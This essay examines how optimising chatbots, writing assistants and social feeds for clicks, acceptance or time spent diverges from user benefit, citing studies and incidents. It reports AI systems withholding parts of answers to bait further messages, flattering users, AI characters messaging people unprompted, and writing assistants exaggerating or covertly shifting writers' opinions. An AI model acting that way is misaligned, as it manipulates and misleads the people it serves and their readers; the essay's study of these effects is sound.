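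The same work shows how inaccurate a proxy can become when a system optimises for it. After several rounds of training, the predictor estimated that CTR for follow-up questions had risen by 120%, but the average gain in a week-long test with real users was 63%. For the writing feature, the estimated gain was 56% and the real gain was 24%. Min and colleagues explain that the predictor was trained on click data from the original system's suggestions and was inaccurate for suggestions that were far more clickable.

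### Useful questions and clickable ones

Yin and colleagues credit the idea of suggestions that lead a conversation to *Leading Conversational Search by Suggesting Useful Questions* (2020), in which Corbin Rosset and colleagues proposed that a suggestion should anticipate what the user will need and not merely continue the current thought. The most useful question in this sense may not be the one that gets the most clicks. Someone who asks a chatbot about headaches might be more likely to click "Which foods secretly cause headaches?" than "When should I see a doctor?", even if they would later be more grateful for the second.

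For two of Baidu's three features, fine-tuning on human-annotated examples raised predicted click-through rate no more than putting a few examples in the prompt. Min and colleagues attribute this to a large difference between what annotators prefer and what users click. The annotators' preferences aren't necessarily better. Annotators may favour thorough questions that look good on a rating sheet, while users know why they opened the app and may need only a suggestion like "shorter".

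Cici's results suggest that the gap need not be large. Clicks and expert ratings improved together, and a defender can fairly say that a product has served people if it offers them more questions they find worth asking. Many people also don't know what to ask next, and a good suggestion may teach them that a fact has an exception or that a draft could be clearer.

A critic would reply that ByteDance's raters judged the suggestions, not what happened afterwards. Neither ByteDance nor Baidu reported asking users whether the answers were worth the click, or whether they had talked for longer than they wanted. Baidu's engineers took the growing gain in CTR during their seven-day test as a sign of a better user experience, but people also click more as they form a habit. Every click on a follow-up question adds a turn to the conversation, and CTR counts it the same whether the user discovers something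 valuable or stays longer than they meant to.

Both companies could have looked for this difference by randomly withholding suggestions from some users and asking all users in the test whether they had found what they came for. If those who saw suggestions talked for longer but were no more satisfied, the extra clicks would look much less like a benefit.

Cici's design limits the potential for harm. The suggestion model does not write the answers, so it cannot leave something out of an answer to make its questions more tempting.

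### Closing offers and "chatbait"

Many assistants also end the answer itself with an offer, such as "Want me to create a shorter summary?" Critics call this chatbait. The Tom's Guide article *Chatbait is the new clickbait* compares it to headlines that promise more than they deliver, and argues that longer conversations give companies training data and better retention figures.

The same model writes both the answer and the follow-up offer. If its training rewards getting another message from the user, it can earn that reward by saving the most useful part of the answer for later. According to MediaCat's *ChatGPT ramps up Chatbait*, some users complained in March 2026 that ChatGPT teased information it then never gave them or that did not exist. Guides on how to tell ChatGPT to stop appeared within two days of the first post about it.

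A closing offer at least follows a request for help, but other companies' bots start conversations that nobody asked for. NextDraft's *All Talk and No Trousers* quotes the journalist Lila Shroff, who looked through the profiles of 20 AI characters on Instagram for *The Atlantic*. All 20 then messaged her first, one of them with "Hey, babe. Miss me?"

These reports show that the behaviour exists, but not how common it is or whether it keeps people talking against their wishes. An offer to turn notes into an email may save the user from thinking of it themselves. They may be delighted to accept, and they can close the window if they don't want it.

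*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 language models on 969 opening messages, a third of them real messages to ChatGPT and the rest rewritten from real ones. It checked for nine faults, including flattery and "engagement hooks", defined as tactics that prolong a chat, encourage return visits or foster dependency beyond what the user asked for. The overall rate of faults fell from 67.3% for xAI's Grok-3 to 13.8% for Grok-4.7, released 19 months later. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which does better than Grok-4.7 on general tests of ability, had a rate of 28.6%. Letting models reason for longer before answering did not reduce the faults.

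Because the researchers selected messages likely to provoke these faults, the rates are much higher than one would expect in everyday use. They also cover all nine faults, so they do not measure how often a model used a hook. But the rapid change at xAI suggests that developers have a lot of control over this kind of behaviour, and that it is not just a side effect of making models more capable.

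Complaints are an unreliable guide to the size of the problem. For *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in 11 situations. Participants readily noticed blatant tactics such as intrusive personal questions, but often accepted flattery and wordiness as normal. Some recognised a tactic and liked the reply anyway because it was comforting or convenient. A lack of complaints may therefore mean that users haven't noticed the manipulation or don't mind it.

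The risks are greatest for people who become attached to a chatbot. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) studied 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm. More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, meaning excessive agreement or flattery. Conversations tended to continue for much longer after expressions of romantic interest or friendship. These 19 people are not typical users, and affection may result from long conversations as much as it prolongs them. Still, a company that measured success by conversation length would have counted some of these conversations among its most successful.

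### What OpenAI says it aims for

In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI says it cares less about clicks or time spent than about whether "you leave the product having done what you came for", and that "less time in the product is a sign it worked". At the same time, it introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions.

This is close to what critics ask for, but it describes OpenAI's aims, not how the company trains its models. OpenAI also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, and takes this as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But people also return out of habit or loneliness. Gmail's count of users who visited on five days out of seven has the same weakness.

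OpenAI had already had trouble with a different proxy, users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In April 2025 it updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, after training that drew on those ratings, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering. It later called the model "too agreeable" and promised to measure long-term usefulness as well as whether people liked an answer at the time. A thumbs-up seems better evidence than a click, since users give it after reading the answer and only to judge it. But people can enjoy praise in the moment and be worse off for it, so even a deliberate rating may differ from a considered preference.

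Advertising could also change the company's incentives. In 2025, OpenAI said it expected satisfied users to pay for subscriptions. That gives it a reason to be useful but no direct reason to prolong a conversation, whereas advertising would. MediaCat speculated that better retention would make ChatGPT more attractive to advertisers, though it had no evidence that this explained the teasers. Advertisers can also pay for the suggestion itself. Shi and colleagues cite reports that a conversational search service was testing "sponsored follow-up questions". Because such a question appears only when somebody pays for it, its designer can no longer say that it only reflects what users want.

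On 3 March 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3 Instant* (2026) announced a new version of ChatGPT's most-used model, promising smoother conversation with fewer "dead ends". Later that month, OpenAI released an update to reduce the teasers at the end of ChatGPT's answers. According to the news aggregator Particle.news, OpenAI wrote in its release notes that users should see fewer phrases such as "you'll never believe" and "I can tell you three things that…". Users on Reddit had called the endings annoying, and some said they had stopped using ChatGPT.

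The update shows that OpenAI could respond within weeks of user complaints, but not whether the teasers came from training that rewarded longer conversations or were an unintended feature of the model's style. Removing a phrase also does not ensure that the first answer is complete, since a model can leave out information without adding a teaser.

The more important test of a closing offer is whether it offers something the user already needed in the answer. Someone who gets a complete summary loses nothing if the assistant then offers to turn it into a table, but a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together should not have to send another message to learn about the one dangerous exception. Reviewers could check for this without knowing anyone's motives by reading a sample of conversations in which users accepted the offer, and counting how often the assistant's next message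 contained something the user had needed in the previous one.

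## AI writing suggestions that people accept and object to

A user can check a three-word reply in Gmail at a glance. AI writing assistants now draft whole paragraphs, including ones that explain people's views on immigration or vaccination. Users need more effort to judge whether a paragraph says what they mean, and they can't see how a stranger will react to it.

Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) describe five linked studies in *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*. People usually preferred an AI's statement of their political opinions to their own, even though it made them seem more extreme and most of them did not want to seem so. A company that optimises its writing assistant for acceptance could therefore raise its acceptance rate while giving people more of something they object to.

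### What writers chose and what readers saw

In the main study, 1,501 British adults each considered three political propositions, such as whether the UK should make COVID-19 vaccination compulsory. For each proposition, the writer rated their agreement from 0 to 100, listed at least two reasons and wrote a paragraph of at least 100 words. A 2025 version of Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote a paragraph based on either the rating, the reasons or the writer's paragraph. The writer edited the AI's paragraph until it reflected their opinion, then said which version they would rather use to explain their view to someone.

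Writers preferred the AI text in 63% of 4,503 choices and their own in 16%, and had no preference in the rest. They edited the AI text only 23% of the time, usually slightly. Convenience is unlikely to explain the preference, because they had already written their own paragraph. In just over half the cases where they preferred the AI text, they said it reflected their opinion better.

A separate group of 10,017 readers rated the paragraphs on 29 qualities without knowing that AI had written any of them. Röttger and colleagues compared the ratings of each writer's own paragraph with those of the AI version, leaving out cases where the writer preferred their own, since those writers would presumably not have sent the AI version. They call any systematic difference a distortion, even a flattering one. They also asked writers to rate from 0 to 100 how far they agreed that they were okay with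 AI changing their writing in each way.

| Readers' impression with AI | Change (points out of 100) | Writers' average tolerance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| More informative | +23.4 | 72.5 |
| Clearer | +9.5 | 80.8 |
| More relevant | +8.7 | 71.7 |
| More extreme in their political opinion | +4.5 | 35.0 |

Writers thus welcomed the largest changes but disliked a smaller one that came with them. AI also made writers seem more confident (+7.8 points), less angry and better educated. All three models changed readers' impressions in similar ways. The changes were about half as large when the model started from the writer's full paragraph rather than from only a rating or a list of reasons.

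Röttger and colleagues compared readers' impressions of writers with what the writers had said about themselves on the same questions. Readers were less accurate when they read the AI version. This supports calling the AI's changes "distortion" rather than corrections to a misleading paragraph, even if people say the AI version reflects their opinion better.

AI does not always push people towards extremes. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 Americans to write about whether money leads to happiness. The share of neutral essays was 69% higher among people who let a model write much of the text than among people who wrote unaided. These heavy users felt their essays were less in their own voice but were just as satisfied with them. The results may differ from those of the British study because its models always received the writer's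 opinion in some form, while the Americans could ask for whatever they liked. The heavy users also chose to rely on the model, and people without a firm opinion may be more inclined to do so.

### A more faithful paragraph that fewer people want

Röttger and colleagues tried three ways to reduce the unwanted changes. The first was a warning. They recruited 669 new writers and showed most of them a message they had to acknowledge before editing the AI text and again before choosing. Some messages described the changes writers like least, for example that AI "tends to make your political opinion seem more extreme", while others described the welcome changes or both. None of the messages significantly affected how often people edited the AI text or preferred it.

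The second was a 113-word prompt that told the model about the problem and asked it not to distort the writer's position. In this experiment, AI made writers seem 7.4 points more extreme without the prompt and 6.2 points more extreme with it, a difference that could easily be chance. The 7.4-point figure is higher than in the main study because the models worked only from lists of reasons, where the effect was strongest. Prompts may work better for other distortions. In *From 'May' to 'Is'* (Belem, Wu and colleagues, 2026), when most of the five models tested reworded a scientific or medical statement, they were 1.5 to 2 times as likely to make it sound more certain as less certain. Prompts reduced these changes but did not eliminate them.

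The third method worked. The researchers used the readers' ratings from the main study to train two reward models. One predicted where readers would place an AI paragraph on a scale from 0 (strongly against the proposition) to 100 (strongly for it). The other used the writer's list of reasons to predict where readers would place the writer's own paragraph. The AI model then wrote ten candidates, and the system calculated how much further from the midpoint each one would seem than the writer's own text:

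d = |predicted position of the AI paragraph − 50| − |predicted position of the writer's paragraph − 50|

It showed the writer the candidate with the smallest penalty, where

penalty = 0.688 × d if d is positive, and 0.448 × |d| if it is not

The weights differ because more writers objected to seeming more extreme than to seeming more moderate. If readers would place the writer's own paragraph at 70, a candidate at 76 has a penalty of 0.688 × 6 = 4.1, and a candidate at 62 has a penalty of 0.448 × 8 = 3.6. The system picks the milder candidate, although it is further from the writer's position.

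This selection reduced the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, and the share of choices in which writers strictly preferred the AI text from 58.9% to 48.8%.

If a company optimising for acceptance ran an A/B test of the two versions, it would drop the one that represents its users' opinions more faithfully, which loses by ten percentage points. This could happen without anyone at the company wanting more extreme political writing, or even knowing that readers perceive it that way, because acceptance rates don't measure readers' perceptions.

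Writers probably missed other qualities that people liked and the selected paragraphs had partly lost, rather than the extremity itself. Selection shrank AI's boost to apparent confidence and clarity by about 27% each, and its boost to apparent knowledge by 17%. Readers tended to see the same paragraphs as extreme, confident and clear, so choosing less extreme paragraphs also meant choosing less confident and less clear ones.

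It may be possible to separate apparent extremity from apparent confidence better. Their correlation was 0.60, so either one accounts for only about 36% of the variation in the other, and many paragraphs must seem confident without seeming extreme. The system scored candidates on political position alone, and one that also scored them for clarity might keep more users. Röttger and colleagues did not test this, and they expect some conflict to be difficult to remove.

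The researchers also did not train a model to maximise acceptance. They think AI companies most likely caused the distortions by training models to produce text that human raters like. This is plausible, since three companies' models erred in the same direction, but the studies did not test it. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that a company choosing between these two versions by acceptance would choose the more distorting one.

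### Suggestions that change the writer's own opinion

A suggestion can affect what writers believe as well as how they appear. Dolan (2026), in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*, describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues with a total of 2,582 people. In the first, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. A second group received suggestions of about 24 words as they typed and could accept them by pressing tab. These came from a model the researchers had instructed to favour testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing.

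On a five-point scale, people who received the suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote unaided. The suggestions also had more effect than the list. Opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of people who accepted none of the suggested text and who would seem, from an acceptance rate, to have ignored the feature.

In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Again, those who saw slanted suggestions moved towards the AI's side, while those who wrote unaided did not. The researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither message reduced the shift. Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you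 write* quotes Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, as saying "nothing helped". According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, about three-quarters of the people who had AI suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced".

Williams-Ceci and colleagues deliberately biased the suggestions, so their experiments show that suggestions can influence people but don't show that optimising for acceptance creates a bias. They also measured opinions only shortly after the writing task, so the shift may fade.

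An earlier study by some of the same researchers hints at what optimising for acceptance would do instead. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society, some with suggestions from a version of GPT-3 that argued for one side. Afterwards, 45% of those whose model favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote unaided. When people argued strongly against the model's assigned side, its suggestions began to follow their view, so the researchers inserted a hidden reminder before the writer's latest sentence to keep the model on that side.

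People also accepted more suggestions when the model shared their opinion. A system trained only to get its suggestions accepted would therefore probably learn to agree with each writer rather than convert everyone to one view. It might then suggest more confident versions of what the writer already thinks, which would fit the pattern Röttger and colleagues found.

### Indian and American writers

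Suggestions can also be biased when nobody intended it. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025) gave 60 Indians and 58 Americans four short writing tasks in English: describing a favourite food, public figure and festival, and writing an email to ask their boss for two weeks' leave. About half the participants had suggestions from GPT-4o, which was given no instructions about culture. The first food it suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

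The researchers measured how similar Indian and American essays were in meaning and wording, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Average similarity rose from 0.48 without suggestions to 0.54 with them. They also trained a simple program to guess which country a writer came from. It was right for 90.6% of unaided essays and 83.5% of essays written with suggestions. For the leave email, which didn't mention food or festivals that could reveal the writer's country, accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%.

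Most of the convergence came from Indian writers changing their essays. Unaided essays about Diwali often described its religious meaning and acts of worship, while those written with AI tended to mention sweets, gifts and family gatherings. Better grammar does not seem to explain this, because AI reduced errors by a similar amount in both countries.

Each group had only 24 to 36 people. The similarity scores compare every Indian essay with every American essay on the same topic, so thousands of comparisons come from a few dozen writers, and the exact size of the effect is uncertain. Still, the program's guesses and the content of the essays suggest an effect in the same direction.

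Indian participants accepted 25% of the suggestions in an average task and Americans 19%, even though the suggestions probably suited the Indians less well. The Indians gained less speed from each suggestion they accepted, and they altered suggestions in slightly more of their tasks (63.5% against 59.4%). A company that looked only at acceptance rates would have wrongly concluded that the feature suited Indians better.

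### Whether a warned writer has made an informed trade

A defender of optimising for acceptance can argue that writers are making an informed choice. People still chose the AI's paragraph after being warned that AI tends to exaggerate political opinions. They may have decided that clearer writing was worth a slightly stronger tone, as a politician might when hiring a speechwriter. They could have toned the paragraph down, but most didn't. A choice made after a warning is also better evidence of a considered preference than an ordinary click.

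This is a fair defence of the writers' right to choose, and it rules out the simplest explanation of their behaviour, that they didn't know AI could do this. But the warning described a general tendency, and a writer can believe it and still think the paragraph on the screen is fine. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) similarly found that detailed labels on flattering chatbots changed what people thought of the AI but did not make them less susceptible to its advice. One possible reason is that people readily accept that a bias affects others but doubt that it affects them.

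To make an informed trade, a writer would need to know how readers will see this paragraph. The reward models that Röttger and colleagues trained could be used to estimate this, but their predictions were off by an average of about 6 points for AI paragraphs and 9 points for writers' own. Errors of that size could easily hide a distortion of 4.5 points. Using the models to choose among many paragraphs can still improve the average, but they are too inaccurate to reliably estimate how much the AI has exaggerated in one writer's case.

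People may also accept text for weaker reasons than a trade implies. For *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people about recordings of their writing sessions with a slanted assistant. Suggestions often arrived before participants had finished thinking, and many accepted any that they broadly agreed with or did not actively dispute. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Participants felt in control throughout because they could change the text later.

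The writers in the British studies were better protected against this because they had written their own paragraph before they saw the AI's. Most people who use a writing assistant haven't written their own version first, so the suggestions they accept are probably weaker evidence of what they wanted to say than the choices Röttger and colleagues recorded.

Some warnings do reduce a chatbot's influence. In an experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), a chatbot argued for a policy in conversations with 1,500 British adults. It moved opinions by 12.6 points out of 100 when it had no label and by 13.1 when a label identified it as AI. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including its aim to persuade, the shift fell to 6.3. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*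 (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that even a general warning roughly halved a chatbot's influence in two experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that companies or others can instruct AI to persuade and that AI may present information selectively.

These warnings may have worked because people can easily treat a chatbot that argues with them as an opponent, and discount its claims once they know its purpose. A suggested sentence, by contrast, appears in the writer's own essay, in the writer's voice, and usually fits their views. This difference would explain why the warnings about writing suggestions failed, but nobody has compared the two settings in a single experiment. The warning study by Röttger and colleagues also had only about 150 to 190 writers in each group, so it could have missed a small effect.

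Even a successful warning would help only the writer. If someone knowingly lets AI exaggerate their opinion, their readers still have not agreed to the exaggeration.

### What readers gain and lose

Röttger and colleagues tested effects on readers in two further studies. In the first, 802 readers played a game that measures trust. For each paragraph, they had 20p and could give some of it to the author. They were told that the author would receive three times what they gave and could return any amount of it. Readers gave an average of 1.56p more for AI-assisted paragraphs than for unaided ones. The difference was 2.49p for the paragraphs that AI had changed most and 0.58p for those it had changed least. The same people wrote both versions, so the extra trust could not reflect any difference in how trustworthy they were.

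In the second, 7,996 readers rated their agreement with propositions before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further towards the author's position than unaided ones. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had changed readers' impressions most, and undetectable where it had changed them least.

These results do not establish that exaggeration made the writing persuasive. The researchers sorted paragraphs by the average change across 20 qualities, and the largest change in the main study was in how informative the text seemed. AI also changed weak writing more than strong writing. In many of the most "distorted" cases, it may simply have replaced a poor paragraph with a clear, informative one, and a reader who changes their mind because of a better explanation has not obviously been harmed.

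Some writers and readers benefit. People whose own paragraphs made them seem unconfident gained about 18 points in apparent confidence, while those who already seemed confident gained fewer than 3. Readers were also much more likely to take AI-assisted writers for native English speakers. Someone with a good argument and poor English may therefore get a fairer hearing.

The clearest loss is that readers get a false picture of what others think. If two people's opinions are at 40 and 60 on a 100-point scale, and AI makes each seem 4 points further from the middle, readers see a gap of 28 points instead of 20, although neither person has changed their mind. One such paragraph does little harm, but people make tens of billions of requests a month for help with writing, according to Röttger and colleagues. Readers who repeatedly see exaggerated disagreement may come to believe that compromise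 is hopeless. Nobody has yet measured whether AI-assisted writing has this effect on public debate.

Repeated rewriting could add to the problem. When Belem and colleagues had a small Claude model paraphrase medical statements, the model raised the expressed certainty of 20% of them after one round and 40% after five. People exaggerate too, and earlier research cited by Belem and colleagues found that the media inflated around 30% of scientific findings. AI may therefore mostly worsen an old problem, but a single widely used model can repeat the same error in a very large number of texts.

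As with suggested replies, a company could detect much of this by asking readers. It could pay people to read a sample of paragraphs, compare their impressions with what the writers say they think, and reject a new version that widens the gap even if more people accept its suggestions. This would cost far less than checking every paragraph, and the company would not have to overrule any individual writer.

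A writing assistant can also offer information or advice instead of finished text. In the American study by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who used the model mainly in this way wrote essays that resembled unaided ones and felt just as much their own. These people chose how to use the model, so the result may partly reflect how they differed from other participants. A company that judged its assistant by acceptance rate would undervalue this kind of help, because little of the model's text ends up in the essay.

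## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

A feed leaves its users less to decide than a writing assistant does. It displays the post itself, so people have usually seen it before they can decide to ignore it. On TikTok, the next video starts when they swipe, so they don't pick it. Companies that run feeds therefore rely less on deliberate choices and more on reactions such as how long someone keeps watching, which are weaker evidence of what people want.

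### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In 2018 Facebook began to rank its feed by a measure it called "meaningful social interactions" (MSI). It said it wanted to show people less from media outlets and brands and more from friends and family. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan reconstructed the method in *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. He used Facebook's public descriptions and internal documents leaked by Frances Haugen, a former employee. The score was a weighted sum like the one X uses, with an adjustment for how close the user was to the person who posted:

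MSI score = closeness × [w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(comment) + w₃ × P(reshare) + …]

A model learned the probabilities from past behaviour, but staff set the weights by hand, and they made a reshare count 30 times as much as a like. Suppose Facebook predicts that a user has a 20% chance of liking a cousin's holiday photo and a 0.5% chance of resharing it. For an angry post about politics, the chances are 5% and 2%. Leaving out comments and closeness, the scores are:

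| Post | Reshare counts 30 times as much as a like | Reshare counts 1.5 times as much |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Holiday photo | 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.35 | 0.20 + 0.0075 = 0.21 |
| Angry post | 0.05 + 0.60 = 0.65 | 0.05 + 0.03 = 0.08 |

The predictions about the user are the same in both columns, but the angry post comes first in one and last in the other. A designer who says the feed only reflects what users do still has to explain why they chose 30.

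In 2019 Facebook realised that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material. Posts that provoked outrage were gaining reach, the opposite of what the company had intended. In 2020 it cut the weight of a reshare from 30 to 1.5 but kept a high weight for comments. Narayanan suspects that this change backfired too, because divisive posts attract comments, but the leaked documents are inconclusive.

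Facebook also surveyed users about which posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world", trained models on the answers, and found that posts with a wider reach were more often "bad for the world". The first successful model suppressed objectionable posts, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook used a weaker version. The company may have given up a better feed to protect how often people opened the app. People may also have opened it less often because they missed something they had enjoyed.

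Narayanan thinks two beliefs left Facebook's engineers with little control over the results. One was that the system should be neutral between kinds of content, apart from posts that broke or nearly broke the rules. The other was that the algorithm would make the best choices, so nobody needed a view about what deserved to spread. The closeness adjustment was an exception, because it favoured friends and family even where that reduced engagement.

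Nobody seems to have intended the outrage, and in 2018 Facebook could fairly have said that it was trying to improve people's feeds. From 2019 it knew more, which made it more responsible.

### How time spent can rise while the user's benefit falls

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that a company can go wrong even if it only wants to make its users happy, though many people blame such results on companies that care more about advertising than about users. In the paper's example, a party host notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that somebody would take the bowl away. If the guest had finished a bowl of salad, refilling it would be more likely to be what the guest wanted.

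Their model gives each user an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and measures benefit by what the deliberate side wants. It has four quantities:

- v is the average value of a post to the deliberate side while it is still interested.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time it takes to view a post.
- q is the probability, after each post, that the deliberate side still wants more.
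- p is the probability that a post hooks the impulsive side, so that the user moves on to the next one without deciding to. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "moreishness".

The deliberate side wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average and gains v − W from each. After that it would like to leave, but the user keeps going until a post fails to hook the impulsive side. This adds p/(1 − p) posts on average, and each costs the user W. Therefore:

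posts viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The deliberate side also decides whether to open the app at all, and will not do so if it expects a net loss. Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8, and the company makes its posts steadily more moreish:

| Moreishness (p) | Posts viewed per visit | Net benefit to the user |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
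| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 (a visit would last 14 posts) | 0 (a visit would cost the user 4) |

In an A/B test that measured time spent, the changes from 0 to 0.5 and from 0.5 to 0.8 would both look like improvements, though each would make the user worse off. At 0.9 the user suddenly quits, and the company does not know why, because it has seen only rising engagement. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to heavy users who announce they are deleting their accounts. They prove that if a company can change only moreishness, the level that maximises time spent leaves the user with no net benefit.

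Longer visits can also be good for users. If p stays at 0 but q rises to 0.89 because the posts hold the deliberate side's interest for longer, the user again views about nine posts, and the net benefit is about 9 instead of 1. A company that records only the length of visits can't distinguish the two cases.

Users can spend more time on a platform and benefit less even when they don't act on impulse. Suppose someone wants to fix a tap and the platform replaces a short video with a long series. If v falls to 1.3 and q rises to 0.9 while p is 0, the person watches 10 videos instead of 5, and the net benefit falls from 5 to 3. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the feed that maximises time can be worse for the user than the best available feed only if its posts are more moreish, or if they hold the user for longer but are worth less.

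The same reasoning shows that engagement is a good target when no post is very moreish and all posts are worth about the same, because the feed that maximises time is then nearly the best for the user. For example, suppose that p is never above 0.05, that v stays within 0.05 of 2, and that the best possible feed would give the user five posts per visit. Maximising time then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 0.6 units, out of roughly 5. Moreishness isn't always bad, since an absorbing post may also be valuable. In that case benefit can rise with time up to a point and fall afterwards.

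The model shows what can happen but does not measure any real feed. A platform could find out how its own feed compares by asking people how satisfied they were after visits of different lengths, or how long they had wanted to stay. In the example with p = 0.8, users would say they wanted five posts and had viewed nine. However, a platform should not simply try to minimise regretted time, because regretted time also falls to zero if people stop using the app.

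### Treating engagement as evidence of value

Companies have far more data on behaviour than on satisfaction, so it would help to know how much each kind of behaviour reveals. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021), in *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, proposed to keep the data and change the target. Instead of adding up likes and clicks with hand-set weights, a system would estimate

P(the user values the item | everything the user did with it)

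They applied this to Twitter's notifications about tweets, using data from millions of users. Nobody can observe value directly, so they tied it to an action Twitter recorded, pressing the "See less often" button, and assumed that people never press it on a tweet they value. They also specified which actions depend on others. For example, a user has to open a tweet before replying to it. They then used three days of data to estimate how strongly each action indicates value, starting from a 50% probability that a user values a given tweet.

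| What the user did | Estimated probability that they valued the tweet |
| --- | --- |
| Clicked on the notification | 65% |
| Watched the video | 77% |
| Clicked on a link in the tweet | 84% |
| Replied | 93% |
| Stayed on the tweet for more than 12 seconds | 95% |

Unlike fixed weights, the model could also account for context. If a user opened a notification from the phone's home screen and then spent a long time on Twitter, the estimated chance that they valued the tweet was 91%. The estimate was 64% if they clicked on the notification inside the app, presumably because they were already using Twitter.

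These results depend heavily on the researchers' assumptions. In one version they ignored that people often open a tweet before pressing "See less often", and most kinds of engagement then appeared to be evidence *against* value. They also assumed that notifications sent at random had no value and that half of those chosen by Twitter's algorithm had value, which comes close to assuming that the algorithm worked. The 93% figure for replies seems high, because people also reply in anger, as Milli and colleagues point out, and an angry user may never press the button.

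Still, this is a more honest way to use engagement, because the designer has to state what counts as value and which behaviour is supposed to reveal it, so that others can disagree. It also gives the designer a reason to collect better evidence, since no one can calculate a credible measure of value from clicks alone.

### What Twitter's ranking amplified

A simpler way to find out what people value is to ask them about the posts in their own feeds. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) did this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023, in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed, which a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then answered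 questions about all the tweets in random order.

The comparison matters because a feed full of angry posts might only mean that someone follows angry people. The table shows how the ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much the answers varied in the chronological feed.

| Measure | Difference in the ranked feed (SD) |
| --- | --- |
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
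| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 |
| Reader's opinion of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's opinion of their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (all tweets) | +0.06 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets (political tweets) | −0.18 |

If the answers followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of the chronological ones, and a difference of 0.24 would put it above about 59%. Among political tweets alone, expressed anger differed by 0.75. These are noticeable changes in what people saw, though most of the changes in how they felt were smaller.

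The last two rows are the most relevant to whether the ranking reflects what users want. Overall, people liked the ranked tweets slightly more than those they would have seen in date order, but they liked the ranked political tweets less. Predicted engagement was a tolerable guide to preference on most subjects but a misleading one on politics, where it also increased anger the most.

Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the same tweets, about twenty for each user. They gave a tweet 1 point if the user wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not, and kept the ten with the highest scores. This feed had less anger, partisanship and hostility than Twitter's, and more happiness. But almost all of the drop in partisanship and hostility came from removing tweets by the user's opponents and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side were about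 as common as in Twitter's feed.

Stated preferences can therefore differ from considered preferences. A person may sincerely prefer a feed that never challenges them but decide on reflection that it is a bad way to learn about politics. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in users' stated preferences in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more from their own side. The researchers' judgement about hostility replaced random tie-breaking but never overrode what users had asked for.

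The audit's participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in general, and they may have tired of answering questions about twenty tweets. The third feed could draw only on tweets that the other two had selected, so the results may understate what ranking by stated preference could do with a larger pool. Twitter, now X, has replaced its ranking system since 2023, so the figures do not describe the current feed.

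### Whether ranking changes political attitudes

Seeing more anger in a feed does not necessarily make people angrier for long. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest test of this, in which some Facebook and Instagram users had a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, and those on Facebook saw less uncivil content. But on both platforms they saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. Neither their political attitudes nor their hostility towards the other party changed significantly. A companion experiment that removed reshared posts also found no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

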